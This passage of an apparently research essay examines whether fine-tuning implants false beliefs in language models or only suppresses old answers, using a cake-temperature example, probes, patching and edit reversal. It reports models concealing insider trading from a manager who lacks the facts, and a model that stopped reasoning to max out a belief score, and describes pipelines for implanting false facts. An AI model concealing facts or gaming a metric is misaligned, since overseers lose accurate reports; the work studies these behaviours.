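| Direct question | −4.50 | −3.60 | −1.20 | 1.70 | 2.89 |
| Oven code | −4.20 | −4.00 | −3.40 | −1.00 | 1.90 |

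At α = 0.75, the mixed model would answer 450°F but write 350°F into the oven code. This suggests that it takes more of the weight change to alter the code than to alter a direct answer. It does not show that the cake model still retains 350°F, because every mixture below α = 1 partly restores the original weights. Plotting the same curves for the invented dish would show whether this gap between direct answers and code is unusual.

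**Patching activations.** The tester gives both models the cake question and replaces some of the cake model's activations with those of the original:

h₁(ℓ, j) ← h₀(ℓ, j)

The remaining layers of the cake model then finish the computation. The result is often expressed as the share of the original log-odds that returns:

R = [L(patched) − L(cake model)] ÷ [L(original) − L(cake model)]

If patching a middle layer changes the log-odds from 2.89 to −4.13, R is −7.02 ÷ −7.39, or 0.95. This high R is not strong evidence that the old answer survived fine-tuning, because the original model had already retrieved 350°F by that layer and the patch copied the answer into the fine-tuned model.

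The result is even evidence against a late block. If the cake model's last layers replaced 350°F with 450°F, they should also have replaced the imported 350°F. They did not, which suggests that the change happened earlier, as in rewritten recall.

Patching in the other direction is a better test for suppression. The tester takes the cake model's middle-layer activations for every token and runs the original model's later layers on them. If the output is 350°F, the cake model's middle layers probably still retrieved it, although the original later layers might have supplied it. The tester can check this by repeating the experiment with a model that learned only 450°F for the invented dish. If the output is again 350°F, the original later layers are supplying that temperature.

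**Removing a direction.** If the tester suspects that a single direction r carries the block, they can delete that part of each activation:

h′ = h − [(h·r) ÷ (r·r)] r

This leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged. Deletion adds no activations from the original model, but the choice of r can still supply the answer. If the tester finds r by comparing texts about 450°F with texts about 350°F, subtracting a large multiple of it may push any model towards 350°F. Xiang and colleagues avoided a similar problem in their unlearning experiments by finding the direction using questions about different authors.

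Searching for the best direction causes the same difficulty. Choosing one of 1,000 directions because it produces 350°F can provide up to about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000), and choosing between two temperatures takes only one bit, so the search alone could supply the answer. The tester should therefore use some implanted facts to select the direction and others to test it.

Minder and colleagues used a related operation that swaps one direction instead of deleting it:

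h̃ = Ph₀ + (I − P)h₁, where P = δδᵀ ÷ ‖δ‖²

P keeps only the part of an activation along the average difference δ, and I − P keeps the rest. The swap made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training documents and, in the Qwen and Llama models tested, better at predicting ordinary text. The researchers concluded that the bias towards the training topic was a form of overfitting.

They did not use the swap to test for surviving answers. It would not be a pure release, because it gives the fine-tuned model one number per token from the original model's computation, and those numbers could be enough to indicate 350°F. Using a fixed average from unrelated text instead of the original model's value would avoid this.

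The table shows what these interventions should do to the two simplified cake models.

| Intervention | Late block | Rewritten recall |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the whole LoRA add-on | 350°F, imported | 350°F, imported |
| Put the original model's middle-layer activations into the cake model | 450°F | 350°F, imported |
| Let the original later layers finish from the cake model's middle-layer activations | 350°F, released if the later layers don't supply it | 450°F |
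| Delete a blocking direction found on other facts | 350°F, released | 450°F or no clear answer |

### Reversing edits from the edited weights alone

The clearest examples of release come from mechanistic editing. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to undo edits without the original weights or any information about the edited fact. They mainly studied ROME, which changes one fact by adding a rank-1 matrix to one of the model's weight matrices.

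They expected the edit to stand out because it has to make the new answer very probable. To find it, they used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 components ordered by size:

W₁ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each σ is the component's size, and u and v are lists of numbers that give its pattern. Youssef and colleagues deleted the few largest components and checked whether the model's next token matched the one it had produced before the edit. They tested 310 edits in each of four models, one edit at a time.

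| Model | Original output after deleting one component | Best result | Components deleted for best result | New answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1% | 94.5% | 11 | 1.3% |
| GPT-J 6B | 32.3% | 80.0% | 14 | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% | 15 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9% | 62.9% | 13 | 26.1% |

In GPT2-XL, the largest component pointed in almost the same direction as the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, so deleting it was usually enough. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit seemed to be spread over several large components.

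The method also brought the full set of next-token probabilities closer to the original. Youssef and colleagues measured the difference by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. For Llama 3, the divergence fell from 10.07 to 0.60. Guessing one token correctly by chance would not usually restore the other probabilities so closely.

The method used only the edited weights, so the restored outputs must have come from information still in them. The best results are somewhat optimistic, since the researchers chose how many components to delete using the same facts they report success on. The score also counts any return to the original output as a success, even if that output does not state the fact. For example, the original GPT2-XL continued a sentence about where a television show was released with "DVD in the US", and the reversed model did the same. This shows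 that the edit is gone, but not that the model has recovered the name of the show's broadcaster.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to reverse some edits and keep others. This is closer to a test for one suppressed answer than deleting whole components, which can remove much more than the block. They attached an adjustable gate between 0 and 1 to every entry of the u and v lists in the largest components. A value near 1 keeps the entry, and a value near 0 shrinks it.

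They assumed that the original model was unavailable, so they needed another target for training the gates. They deleted the largest components, as Youssef and colleagues had done, and used the resulting model's output as the target for the facts they wanted to restore. They also penalized changes at all tokens except the last token of the subject, which is where methods such as ROME assume that the model recalls a fact.

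In one test, they edited 100 facts in Llama 3 8B with ROME, then tried to reverse 50 of the edits. Before reversal, the model already produced the original next token for 28 per cent of those 50 facts. Deleting whole components raised this to 79 per cent, but only 31 per cent of the other facts kept their edited output. With the gates, the model produced the original token for 76 per cent of the first group and kept the edited output for 84 per cent of the second. The edits were therefore in parts of the matrix separate enough for some to be reversed while most of the others stayed in place.

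The method worked less well for MEMIT, which spreads edits over several layers. In the same model, the gates restored the original output for 59 per cent of the chosen facts and preserved 55 per cent of the other edits. Jiang and colleagues also tried the method on edits made with AlphaEdit, which Slocum and colleagues had used for mechanistic editing, and the figures were 50 and 57 per cent.

Jiang and colleagues compared their gates with a simpler approach that used AlphaEdit to write the target outputs back into the model. For the ROME edits in Llama 3, this restored the same 76 per cent of the chosen facts and preserved 91 per cent of the other edits. The approach writes an answer into the model, but that answer came from the edited weights rather than the original model. An intervention can therefore add something to a model and still show that the model had stored the answer.

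These results support the wrapper hypothesis for some mechanistic edits, but they don't establish it for synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). An editor such as ROME changes only one known matrix. SDF makes thousands of small adjustments, often across many matrices, and may change the recall process itself. If deleting large components fails to reverse SDF, the old answer may be gone, or the new one may just not be concentrated in those components.

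### Choosing between successful interventions

Several interventions may restore the same answer. Suppose one component in the cake model detects questions about cakes and a later one uses that signal to replace 350°F. Disabling either component would restore the original answer, so restoring it by disabling one doesn't show that the whole block is in that component. The model might also have two separate blocks, each sufficient by itself. Disabling just one would then leave the answer unchanged, and a tester who tried them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

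An intervention can also create activations that the model would never produce itself. Later layers did not learn to process these, so their output may not be good evidence of how the model normally works. Minder and colleagues encountered this problem with Gemma 3 1B. As a comparison, they repeated their swap along directions between pairs of activations taken from random points in chat text. Even these swaps disrupted the Gemma model, probably because fine-tuning had moved its activations far from those of the original model. The swap along the average difference also failed to improve its predictions on ordinary text, and the researchers could not isolate the effect of the topic bias in this model.

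A tester who alters the cake model should also make similar random changes of the same size, and check that the model still answers ordinary questions. If random changes also move the answer away from 450°F, that movement is weak evidence. A consistent return to 350°F is more informative, especially if the invented-dish model doesn't move towards 350°F too.

Like retraining, a successful release doesn't show which temperature the model was using beforehand, so the tester should run the electricity estimate both before and after the intervention. Suppose that deleting a direction changes the direct answer from 450°F to 350°F. If the estimate was $25,200 (the cost at 350°F) both times, the direction affected the stated temperature but not the one used in the calculation, as expected under suppression. If the estimate changes from $34,200 to $25,200, the direction also carried the new temperature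 into the calculation, so it did more than block the final answer. If the estimate stays at $34,200, the direct answer and the calculation depend on different parts of the model, and an in-between state becomes more plausible for the altered model than for the fine-tuned model before the deletion.

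## How the training method shapes the result

A late block and rewritten recall can both make the cake model answer 450°F. The training text probably helps determine which one fine-tuning produces. Direct assertion training rewards the model only for the answer, while training on synthetic documents also rewards it for predicting sentences that use the temperature, explain it and connect it to other things.

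### What each method rewards

Both methods minimise a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model gives the training text a higher probability. For a text with tokens t₁ to tₙ:

loss = −[ln P(t₁) + ln P(t₂ | t₁) + … + ln P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

In direct assertion training, the loss usually covers only the answer to a question. Once the model gives the answer "450" a probability of 0.99, that token adds only about 0.01 to the loss and produces almost no gradient to change the model further.

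In a synthetic document, most of the loss comes from tokens outside the false claim itself. For example, a trade article might explain that bakeries replace their oven seals often because cakes need 450°F, and then estimate the cost. Blocking the original answer late in the network would do little to help the model predict these sentences. Changing what the model recalls about cakes could help with all of them, although the model could also learn each consequence separately.

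Sutradhar and Roger trained models to accept facts supplied in a prompt and found that training on short answers had limits. An early training set with answer-only examples made the models follow the false fact 90 per cent of the time, but they also named the prompt as their source more often. Adding more short question-and-answer pairs to a later training set did not increase acceptance. The pairs contained no reasoning, and they did not teach the model to use the facts in other tasks.

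The document format may matter less than the content. Slocum and colleagues also generated conversations in which an assistant stated and explained the false fact. In one, the assistant told a user planning a course for apprentice chefs that baking a cake at 450°F gives it a dark crust and makes it rise quickly. Training on the assistant's replies alone worked less well than training on documents, but training on both sides of the conversation worked equally well. The user's messages may have helped by adding situations in which the temperature matters, or only by adding text.

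### The document pipeline

Slocum and colleagues based their pipeline on the one Wang and colleagues had used. For the cake claim, it has six steps:

1. The starting point is a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which cakes bake at 450°F. It gives background, reasons and consequences as well as the claim.
2. A language model lists types of document that could exist in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
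3. For each type, it proposes specific documents and writes them out, at about 500 tokens each.
4. It criticises and revises the drafts.
5. The researchers put the same short marker at the start of every document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Both measures make the model less likely to bring up cakes in unrelated conversations.
6. The target model, which is already a chat model, trains on the mixture by predicting each next token, as in pretraining. The marker doesn't count towards the loss.

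The 40,000 documents for one fact contain about 20 million tokens. Generating them cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

Sutradhar and Roger varied their documents more systematically, combining 18 document types with six styles, three lengths and four ways of handling the claim: stating it, assuming it, mentioning it in passing, or supporting it with detail. A final edit removed hedging and any allusion to the true version. The documents therefore let the model practice using a claim but not defending it against the original answer. Even so, a model trained on them dismissed the true version of one fact as outdated.

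### Which features of the documents matter

The earlier comparison with paraphrases was part of a wider test of diversity, in which Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. Indirect use improved greatly as the number of prompts increased, while direct answers hardly changed.

In another experiment, the researchers started with poor documents that contradicted the description of the world, referred to the claim vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Having Claude revise them to match the description better or support the claim more directly helped substantially, while making them more realistic helped much less. One round of revision improved the final result, but a second made no difference or slightly weakened it.

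The apparent credibility of the sources had almost no effect. The researchers replaced the people and institutions in the documents with famous real ones, with believable invented ones, or with none at all, and the models accepted the claims equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday language did reduce acceptance on some tests, especially when the model had to compare technical descriptions of the true and false versions. But this change often made the documents more generic too, so it isn't clear which difference reduced acceptance.

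A person learning about baking from others would normally trust a culinary institute more than a stranger. The source didn't matter for the models, which suggests that the documents work more through repetition and connection than by offering good evidence. The models may still believe the claim, since people also acquire beliefs from poor sources.

The amount of text matters more for egregious facts than for plausible ones. When researchers compared training on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, most of the change appeared between 2,000 and 10,000, or about one to five million tokens, but egregious facts continued to benefit from more. Repeating a smaller set of documents for the same number of training steps worked well for plausible facts. For one egregious fact, however, acceptance on open-ended questions was 50 per cent with 2,000 documents, compared with 80 per cent with 40,000.

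A cake model that gives mixed answers may therefore be only partly trained. Before calling the mixture an in-between state, the tester could continue training the model on new documents and see whether the mixture persists. If the model gradually comes to use 450°F in every context, the earlier mixture was a stage in belief revision, not a stable state.

Plain explanatory text, with no imagined author or setting, was less effective than documents, even with the same number of tokens. Mechanistic editing with AlphaEdit was also less effective. AlphaEdit changes which answer follows a particular subject, so Slocum and colleagues had to split the description of the world into single-sentence edits. The edited models often adopted one aspect or consequence of the claim but not a coherent whole. Adding many rewordings of each edit didn't consistently help, so a lack of varied wording can't fully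 explain the weaker results.

### When an implanted fact does not change actions

Training on documents doesn't always affect what a model does. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses changed the sentiment of the models' answers to closely related questions, but had no such effect on loosely related questions or other tasks. The paper compares this with the training on political conversations described earlier, which affected a separate task on gender bias.

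Synthetic documents succeeded in the oven-code task, which seems to conflict with this result, but the oven code needs a temperature and the implanted claim supplies one. A fact about factory farming doesn't determine a dinner recommendation unless the model also gives weight to animal suffering. A model that accepts a fact but doesn't act on it may therefore lack a relevant goal rather than the belief. Training on conversations that express political preferences comes closer to teaching such a goal. The comparison also used different subjects for the two methods, so it can't separate the effect of training format from that of content.

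### Repeating a false answer during continued pretraining

*Layer of Truth* used a method that falls between direct assertion training and synthetic documents. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 items, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. For one item, the wrong answer was that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. The texts presented each wrong answer in varied wording and in the styles of social media, encyclopedias, news, forums and academic writing, but did not describe a detailed world in which that answer was true.

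When 10 per cent of the texts gave the wrong answers, the models preferred those answers 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to between 27 and 33 per cent when half the texts were wrong, and to over 55 per cent when at least 90 per cent were. The share of ambiguous answers stayed roughly between 25 and 35 per cent, so training mostly replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

At a ratio of one half, the other texts still taught the correct answers, so the models' resistance to the false answers could come from those texts as well as from pretraining. Replacing the correct texts with unrelated ones would show whether the models still resisted.

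The researchers used a logit lens to see where the preference changed. This method applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers, giving each possible token a logit, the raw score that the model normally converts into a probability. When the model was trained only on false answers, the correct answer's logit at layer 36 was on average about 7.3 below the wrong answer's. When half the texts were false, it was about 1.5 below, and when a tenth were false, it remained 3 to 4 above in the late layers. Most of the reversal occurred from layer 25 onwards.

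This looks like a late block, but earlier layers may represent the answer in a form that the final output step can't read. With a logit lens, a change in recall could then appear only near the end. Copying activations from a clean model also restored the correct preference in up to 56.8 per cent of cases, but those activations supply the answer, so this doesn't show that the fine-tuned model still held it.

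The training also made the models worse at following instructions. They often gave long or malformed responses when asked for a yes-or-no answer or a particular data format. Failing to give the correct answer in one of these formats is therefore weaker evidence of a changed belief than giving a wrong answer to an ordinary question.

### Voice, character and emergent misalignment

Some fine-tuning methods change which claims a model asserts without training it on those claims. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares three such methods, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B.

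For persona question-and-answer training, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in-character answers to the same 300 general questions for each of 15 historical personas, including Darwin and some invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. The questions included who the persona was and which smell brought back a memory.

Character training began with a short description of the persona's voice and worldview. Another model wrote answers that matched this description, and Llama was trained to favor these over its own out-of-character answers. It was then trained on reflections in which the persona described itself.

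Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after a model is trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. After Llama was trained on bad medical advice, about 6 per cent of its responses to unrelated open-ended questions were misaligned.

For each persona, the researchers prepared 120 statements that people of the persona's time would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that light travels through an ether. A second set contained false statements on similar topics that people of that time would also have rejected. The researchers tested the misaligned models on false statements in 13 categories, from Holocaust denial to simple geography errors.

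The researchers refitted the truth probe on each fine-tuned model and put the scores on a common scale:

calibrated score = (score − average score of false statements) ÷ (average score of true statements − average score of false statements)

The average known falsehood scores 0 and the average known truth scores 1, so a shift of +0.05 means a claim moved 5% of the way from the false average to the true one.

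Both behavioural tests inserted each claim as something the model had just said. One test measured whether the model defended the claim after being told that many experts disagreed. The other measured whether the model reasoned from the claim when asked a question whose answer depended on it.

| Training | Shift in the probe | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona questions and answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
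| Character training | +0.124, relative to matched falsehoods | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28, on two categories | 56% | 82% |

The probe figures measure different things. The first is how far the claims themselves moved, while the figure for character training is how much further they moved than the matched falsehoods, at layer 30. It is fairer to compare both kinds of persona training on this second measure at layer 56, where character training scores +0.201 and persona questions and answers score −0.029. For emergent misalignment, the probe shift covers only denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people behind them, while the behavioural percentages cover all 13 categories.

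#### Why the persona training had little effect

Training on persona questions and answers taught the models to speak like Darwin, which didn't require them to treat Victorian science as true. They often retracted a false claim while staying in character. They could stand by a claim when challenged, since they defended 64.9 per cent of the statements that were accepted in Victorian times and still are today.

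More training of a similar kind didn't close the gap. After training on 7,049 examples in the voice of Ada Lovelace, Llama defended 3.3 per cent of the claims and reasoned from 25.8 per cent. After the same number of examples of bad medical advice, it defended 45.8 per cent and reasoned from 90.8 per cent. The Lovelace examples did not specifically train the tested claims, so these results can't show how much direct assertion training would change a claim that it rewarded.

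#### What character training changed

Character training made Llama behave much more like a model that had revised its beliefs. It defended old falsehoods, and it denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. But the probe still scored the old falsehoods well below ordinary truths, so the internal evidence for revision is weaker than the behavioural evidence.

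The size of the internal change also depends on how the researchers measured it. Character training rotated the truth direction substantially, with an average cosine of 0.40 between the old and new directions at layer 56, compared with 0.82 for persona questions and answers. With the original probe and scale, the claims moved only about 0.04 further than the matched falsehoods. Keeping the original direction but resetting the scale on the trained model raised this difference to 0.39. The difference was positive each time, but no single figure measures how much belief changed.

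The refitted probe might also have detected which claims belonged to the persona's era. To check this, the researchers removed the direction that best separated claims people had accepted from those they had rejected. In Llama, 61 per cent of the difference remained. Era can account for some of the result, but probably not all of it.

The main caveat is that the researchers tested both kinds of persona-trained model with a prompt telling them to be the historical figure. Models given only the prompt defended fewer claims than character-trained models did, so the training must have had an effect. But the behavioural results don't show how much of that effect would remain without the prompt. If a character-trained model returned to modern science without it, that would fit pretence better than belief revision.

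#### What emergent misalignment changed

The misaligned Llama model moved furthest towards treating falsehoods about atrocities as true, and an original probe with its original scale also detected the shift. The model had no persona prompt, so the shift is harder to dismiss as obedience to an instruction.

The behavioural results are less specific than the probe's. The model also defended simple factual errors at a high rate, although the probe's scores for those errors hardly moved. It stood by only 35 per cent of true statements, so it did not defend everything equally. A general tendency to favour false or harmful answers could explain much of this behaviour without the model treating each claim as true. The 56 and 82 per cent figures are therefore weak evidence about any particular belief.

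### Training a model to accept facts in its prompt

Ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning requires training a new model for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger instead tried to train one model to treat any fact in its prompt as existing knowledge. Each training example placed a fact inside a special tag in the system prompt, followed by a document that presupposed it, and they computed the loss only on the document.

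The training data included documents about true facts so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. It also included ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, which the model was trained to answer as the original model would. These requests were important because training on documents alone made the model assert some false facts even without the tag.

The belief rate is the share of responses in which the model acts on the fact without naming the tag or prompt as its source in either the answer or the reasoning. Qwen3-8B's rate on simple questions about facts it had not trained on rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The increase was roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of training facts.

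These test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. After training on 4,000 facts, the rate was about 0.76 on the generated facts and about 0.6 on false claims from two public datasets. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, had mostly learned to follow the tag. It followed about 90 per cent of the false facts, but its belief rate never exceeded 0.2 because it usually cited the prompt.

The 8-billion-parameter model answered questions about consequences and made estimates almost as well as models trained on each fact separately, except for events after the knowledge cutoff. It remained weaker than those models when someone challenged the claim. Its training makes full belief revision less likely, because it learned to depend on the tag and to keep the original answer when the tag was missing, so at most it adopted the new answer temporarily.

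### Looking for signs of falsity with the Jacobian lens

Because a trained model might follow a fact while still representing it as false, Sutradhar and Roger also examined its activations with a Jacobian lens. This method translates the activations at layer ℓ into scores for possible output tokens:

scores = U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ, and J_ℓ is a matrix that approximates how changes at that layer affect the final layer. The model's normalisation step, norm, then rescales the result, and its output matrix, U, converts it into token scores. This method differs from a logit lens because it translates the activations through J_ℓ.

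The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count across layers 16 to 28 at the end of the tag, just after the model had read the fact.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
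| Trained on documents about one false fact | False facts implanted in other models | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | False | 0.013 |

After training, the tagged falsehoods looked almost the same as tagged truths by this measure. Fitting a separate lens to each trained model did not change the result, so an outdated lens is unlikely to explain it. This is good evidence that the models do not internally label a claim "false" in words while stating it.

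A model could still keep the original answer without using such a label. The lens detects concepts that push the model towards particular words, and training reduced this signal even for false statements outside the tag. In one such test, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. Counting how often "350" appears while the cake model writes oven code would test more directly whether it still uses the old temperature.

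In the model trained only on documents, a claim's falsity count also had almost no correlation with whether the model kept the claim after two challenges (0.03). After further training with reinforcement learning, the model was less likely to keep claims with higher counts (a correlation of −0.37).

### When training rewards the test result

In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The reward that Sutradhar and Roger used measured nearly the same thing as their belief rate, so they warn that a higher rate might show only that the model had learned to stop mentioning the tag.

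In one failed attempt, the researchers used an early version of the reward that gave some credit for indirect references to the prompt. The models then followed the false facts 95 per cent of the time, but 78 to 93 per cent of those responses still cited the prompt when the question was direct. In another, the researchers required at least 200 characters of reasoning, but many models' shortest passing responses reached the answer without much real reasoning.

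At a higher learning rate, the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning, and its belief rate reached the maximum of 1.0. It had few opportunities to mention the source because it wrote so little reasoning. The score is therefore not evidence that the model accepted the facts any more deeply.

Selecting a method by its test results creates a milder form of this problem. Slocum and colleagues, for example, wrote 20 system prompts for each claim and kept the one that scored highest when the model compared the true and false versions. This is a reasonable way to give prompting its best chance, but the winning score is probably somewhat inflated. Sutradhar and Roger partly avoided this kind of bias by testing tasks, challenges and activations that the reward did not use.

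### Accepting invented things as real

Training on synthetic documents can also make a model more willing to accept things that nobody implanted. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking whether various things were real or fictional, beginning the answer with "It is" and comparing the probabilities of the next word:

p(real) = P("real") ÷ [P("real") + P("fictional")]

One test paired 24 invented names, including a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River, with real things of the same type. The original Qwen3-8B gave the invented things an average probability of being real, p(real), of 0.008. Across 25 models that had each learned one false fact from documents, the average rose to 0.343. For the model trained to accept tagged facts, it was 0.116. Confidence in the real things hardly changed.

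The effect was much smaller for famous fictional things, such as Hogwarts, whose average rose from 0.002 to 0.063 in the models trained on one fact. The documents seem to have weakened the models' doubts about unfamiliar names more than their knowledge of well-known fiction. This may be because synthetic documents often describe invented people, institutions and research with complete confidence.

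Training a model on an implanted claim may also make it accept unfamiliar research more readily, which could make the claim look more deeply believed than it is. For example, if a model trained on the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F accepts invented research supporting that temperature, it may be relying on the claim or just accepting unfamiliar research more readily. Asking it about equally convincing invented research on a subject absent from its training, such as the best temperature for storing paint, would help distinguish these explanations.

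## Concealment, pretence, self-deception and doublethink

Suppose the cake model answers 450°F when asked but uses 350°F in its electricity estimates, and the invented-dish control has ruled out an ordinary failure of generalisation as the cause. People also say one thing and rely on another, and what we call it depends on why they do it. Concealment, pretence, self-deception and doublethink each require something more than this split between what is said and what is relied on, and most of the tests so far detect only the split.

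### Concealment

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the problem with a machine that flips two coins. One coin determines whether the machine trades on inside information, and the other determines whether it admits this. A quarter of the time, the machine trades and doesn't admit it, which looks like a cover-up. But the second coin is independent of the first and of what anyone will believe, so the false report's tendency to mislead has no effect on how often the machine gives it.

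A model conceals that cakes bake at 350°F only if it prefers to answer 450°F partly because the listener would otherwise learn the truth. That preference should therefore weaken when the listener already knows the correct temperature. A mismatch between a truth probe and the output doesn't show concealment, because the same mismatch would appear if fine-tuning had attached 450°F to every question about cakes, regardless of who asked.

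Shkolnikov tested for such an effect in two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In the prompt, a trading agent receives a tip about a merger and trades on it. Its manager then asks whether it received non-public information before the announcement. In one version, the manager knows only what the agent reports. In the other, she has already seen the tip. With no money at stake in the answer, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when the manager hadn't seen the tip, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. These figures average over positively framed questions, where the differences were 59 and 25 points, and negatively framed ones, where they were 8 points and 1 point.

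This is evidence that a listener's knowledge can affect a model's preference. However, the version in which Amy knows also restates the true answer, which could make an honest reply more probable whoever was listening. A follow-up experiment on how Amy's knowledge was worded was inconclusive.

A test of the cake model should therefore vary what the listener knows without mentioning either temperature. One listener could be an apprentice who will rely on the answer, and the other a baker who has the standard recipe in front of her and wants to fill in a form. The table gives invented log-odds of 450°F against 350°F.

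| Model | Apprentice | Baker with the recipe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake model | 2.89 | 0.80 | 2.09 |
| Invented-dish model | 2.70 | 2.55 | 0.15 |

The second row shows how much the change of listener matters when there is no old answer to hide. The remaining difference of 1.94 would be good evidence of concealment, especially if it also appeared with other pairs of listeners and other wordings. If the difference were close to zero, the model could still be suppressing 350°F, but probably not to keep the listener from learning it. A difference close to zero is more likely after assertion-level fine-tuning, which rewards 450°F whatever the listener knows.

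Asking the model afterwards which temperature it really had in mind is a weaker test. Shkolnikov told models to choose secretly from ten options and reply only that they had done so. Their later reports were spread across all ten, because nothing in the conversation had fixed a choice. When the prompt specified the secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9 per cent of the probability. The cake model is different because its weights could have stored 350°F before the conversation began. But a later admission is still an answer to a new question, and it may not describe what caused the earlier answer.

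Even a clear listener effect would not show that the model had developed a deceptive strategy by itself. Shkolnikov gave Alpha a reason to hide the tip, then also told it how to do so. The added instruction raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, so the motive alone had much less effect than the motive and instruction together. The researchers supplied the cake model's false answer themselves, so the model is more like someone reading from a misleading script.

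### Pretence

Pretence, unlike belief, stays within a context, and the pretender can drop it when something outside that context is at stake. A child who serves mud as chocolate cake doesn't expect anyone to eat it. Someone who believes a claim may check it more carefully when the stakes rise, but has no other answer to give in its place.

Drawing inferences from a claim isn't enough to distinguish belief from pretence. Tumulty (2011), in *Delusions and Not-Quite-Beliefs*, discusses four marks of belief proposed by Lisa Bortolotti: inferential links with other attitudes, some sensitivity to evidence, some effect on behaviour, and an ability to give reasons. Tumulty objects that people also draw inferences from claims they only hypothesise, and that an effect on behaviour needs further qualification to separate believing from hypothesising. Sensitivity to evidence and the ability to give reasons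 are more distinctive, but the reasons must bear on whether the claim is true.

For example, the cake model might defend 450°F by saying that high heat sets the crumb quickly. That is the right kind of reason for believing the claim, unlike the reason that users expect the answer. But an actor playing a chef could say the same thing, so the tester has to ask for reasons in a setting that the role doesn't cover.

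Changing the stakes is another way to look for the limits of a role. In one experiment, Shkolnikov told the models that Alpha and its portfolio were fictional, that they did not receive Alpha's gains, and that their own performance was scored separately. Some prompts then made concealment good for Alpha but bad for the model's score. The model's score shifted the preference by about 6 points in Gemma and 11 in Qwen, compared with 1 and 3 points for Alpha's gains. When the two conflicted, preferences moved towards the model's score by about 5 points in Gemma and 8 in Qwen.

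These results are exploratory, partly because the models represented Alpha's payoff less reliably and the two kinds of stake were not comparable in size. They still suggest a model may leave a role gradually. A tester who counts only complete reversals could miss pretence, so the change in log-odds is again a more useful measure than the final answer.

The models also didn't consistently pursue their character's goal. Telling Alpha to maximise quarterly returns increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains and by 3 points even when concealment forfeited them. The increases for Qwen were 9 and 4 points. A person playing a greedy trader would presumably confess if confessing protected the gains. The models may have been reproducing how greedy traders usually behave, but they may also not have understood the payoff properly, since Shkolnikov's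 checks on this fell below standard.

For the cake model, the tester could set a conversation in a fictional bakery, then say that part of the answer will control a real oven. If the model keeps 450°F in the fictional recipe but sends 350°F to the real oven, pretence becomes much more likely. Mentioning a real oven could also hint that the first answer was wrong. The tester can check for this by raising the stakes in the same way for some true statements, and can calibrate the test on models openly instructed to pretend.

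### Davidson's divided mind

A speaker can conceal or pretend while holding a single, consistent belief. Self-deception is harder to describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* sets out two paradoxes that arise if we model it on deceiving someone else. A person would have to believe a claim is false, as the deceiver, and also believe it is true, as the deceived. She would also have to carry out a plan to deceive herself without her knowledge of the plan defeating it.

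In an essay reprinted in *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) accepts that a self-deceiver can hold contradictory beliefs. A man can believe that he is bald and also believe that he is not bald, but he can't believe the single, obvious contradiction that he is both. Davidson concludes that something must keep the two beliefs apart, and he describes this as a boundary between parts of the mind. The boundary is a device for describing the person coherently. It need not be permanent, and nobody discovers it by introspection.

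His main example is Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and has good reason to expect a third failure. The thought is painful, so he dwells on his charm and his acquaintance with the examiner until he believes that he will pass. For Davidson, this is self-deception if four things are true:

- Carlos has evidence that leads him to think failure more likely than success.
- That thought motivates him to do something that will make him believe the opposite, even if he only directs his attention elsewhere.
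- He does it with the intention of producing the new belief.
- The original thought and the new belief exist together, and in the strongest cases the first keeps the second in place.

The cake model could meet part of the last condition if it has a late block. If the block responds to the 350°F that the middle layers retrieve, the old answer is helping to produce the new one. Removing the representation of 350°F from the middle layers should then make 450°F less probable. If the block responds only to the word "cake", the removal should make little difference. Unlike an ordinary truth probe, this intervention would test whether the old answer sustains the new one.

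The second and third conditions are hard to apply to the cake model. Carlos does something to himself for a reason, whereas researchers chose the model's training text and a training program adjusted its weights. A lasting division between 350°F and 450°F would resemble the result of Davidson's process but would have arisen differently.

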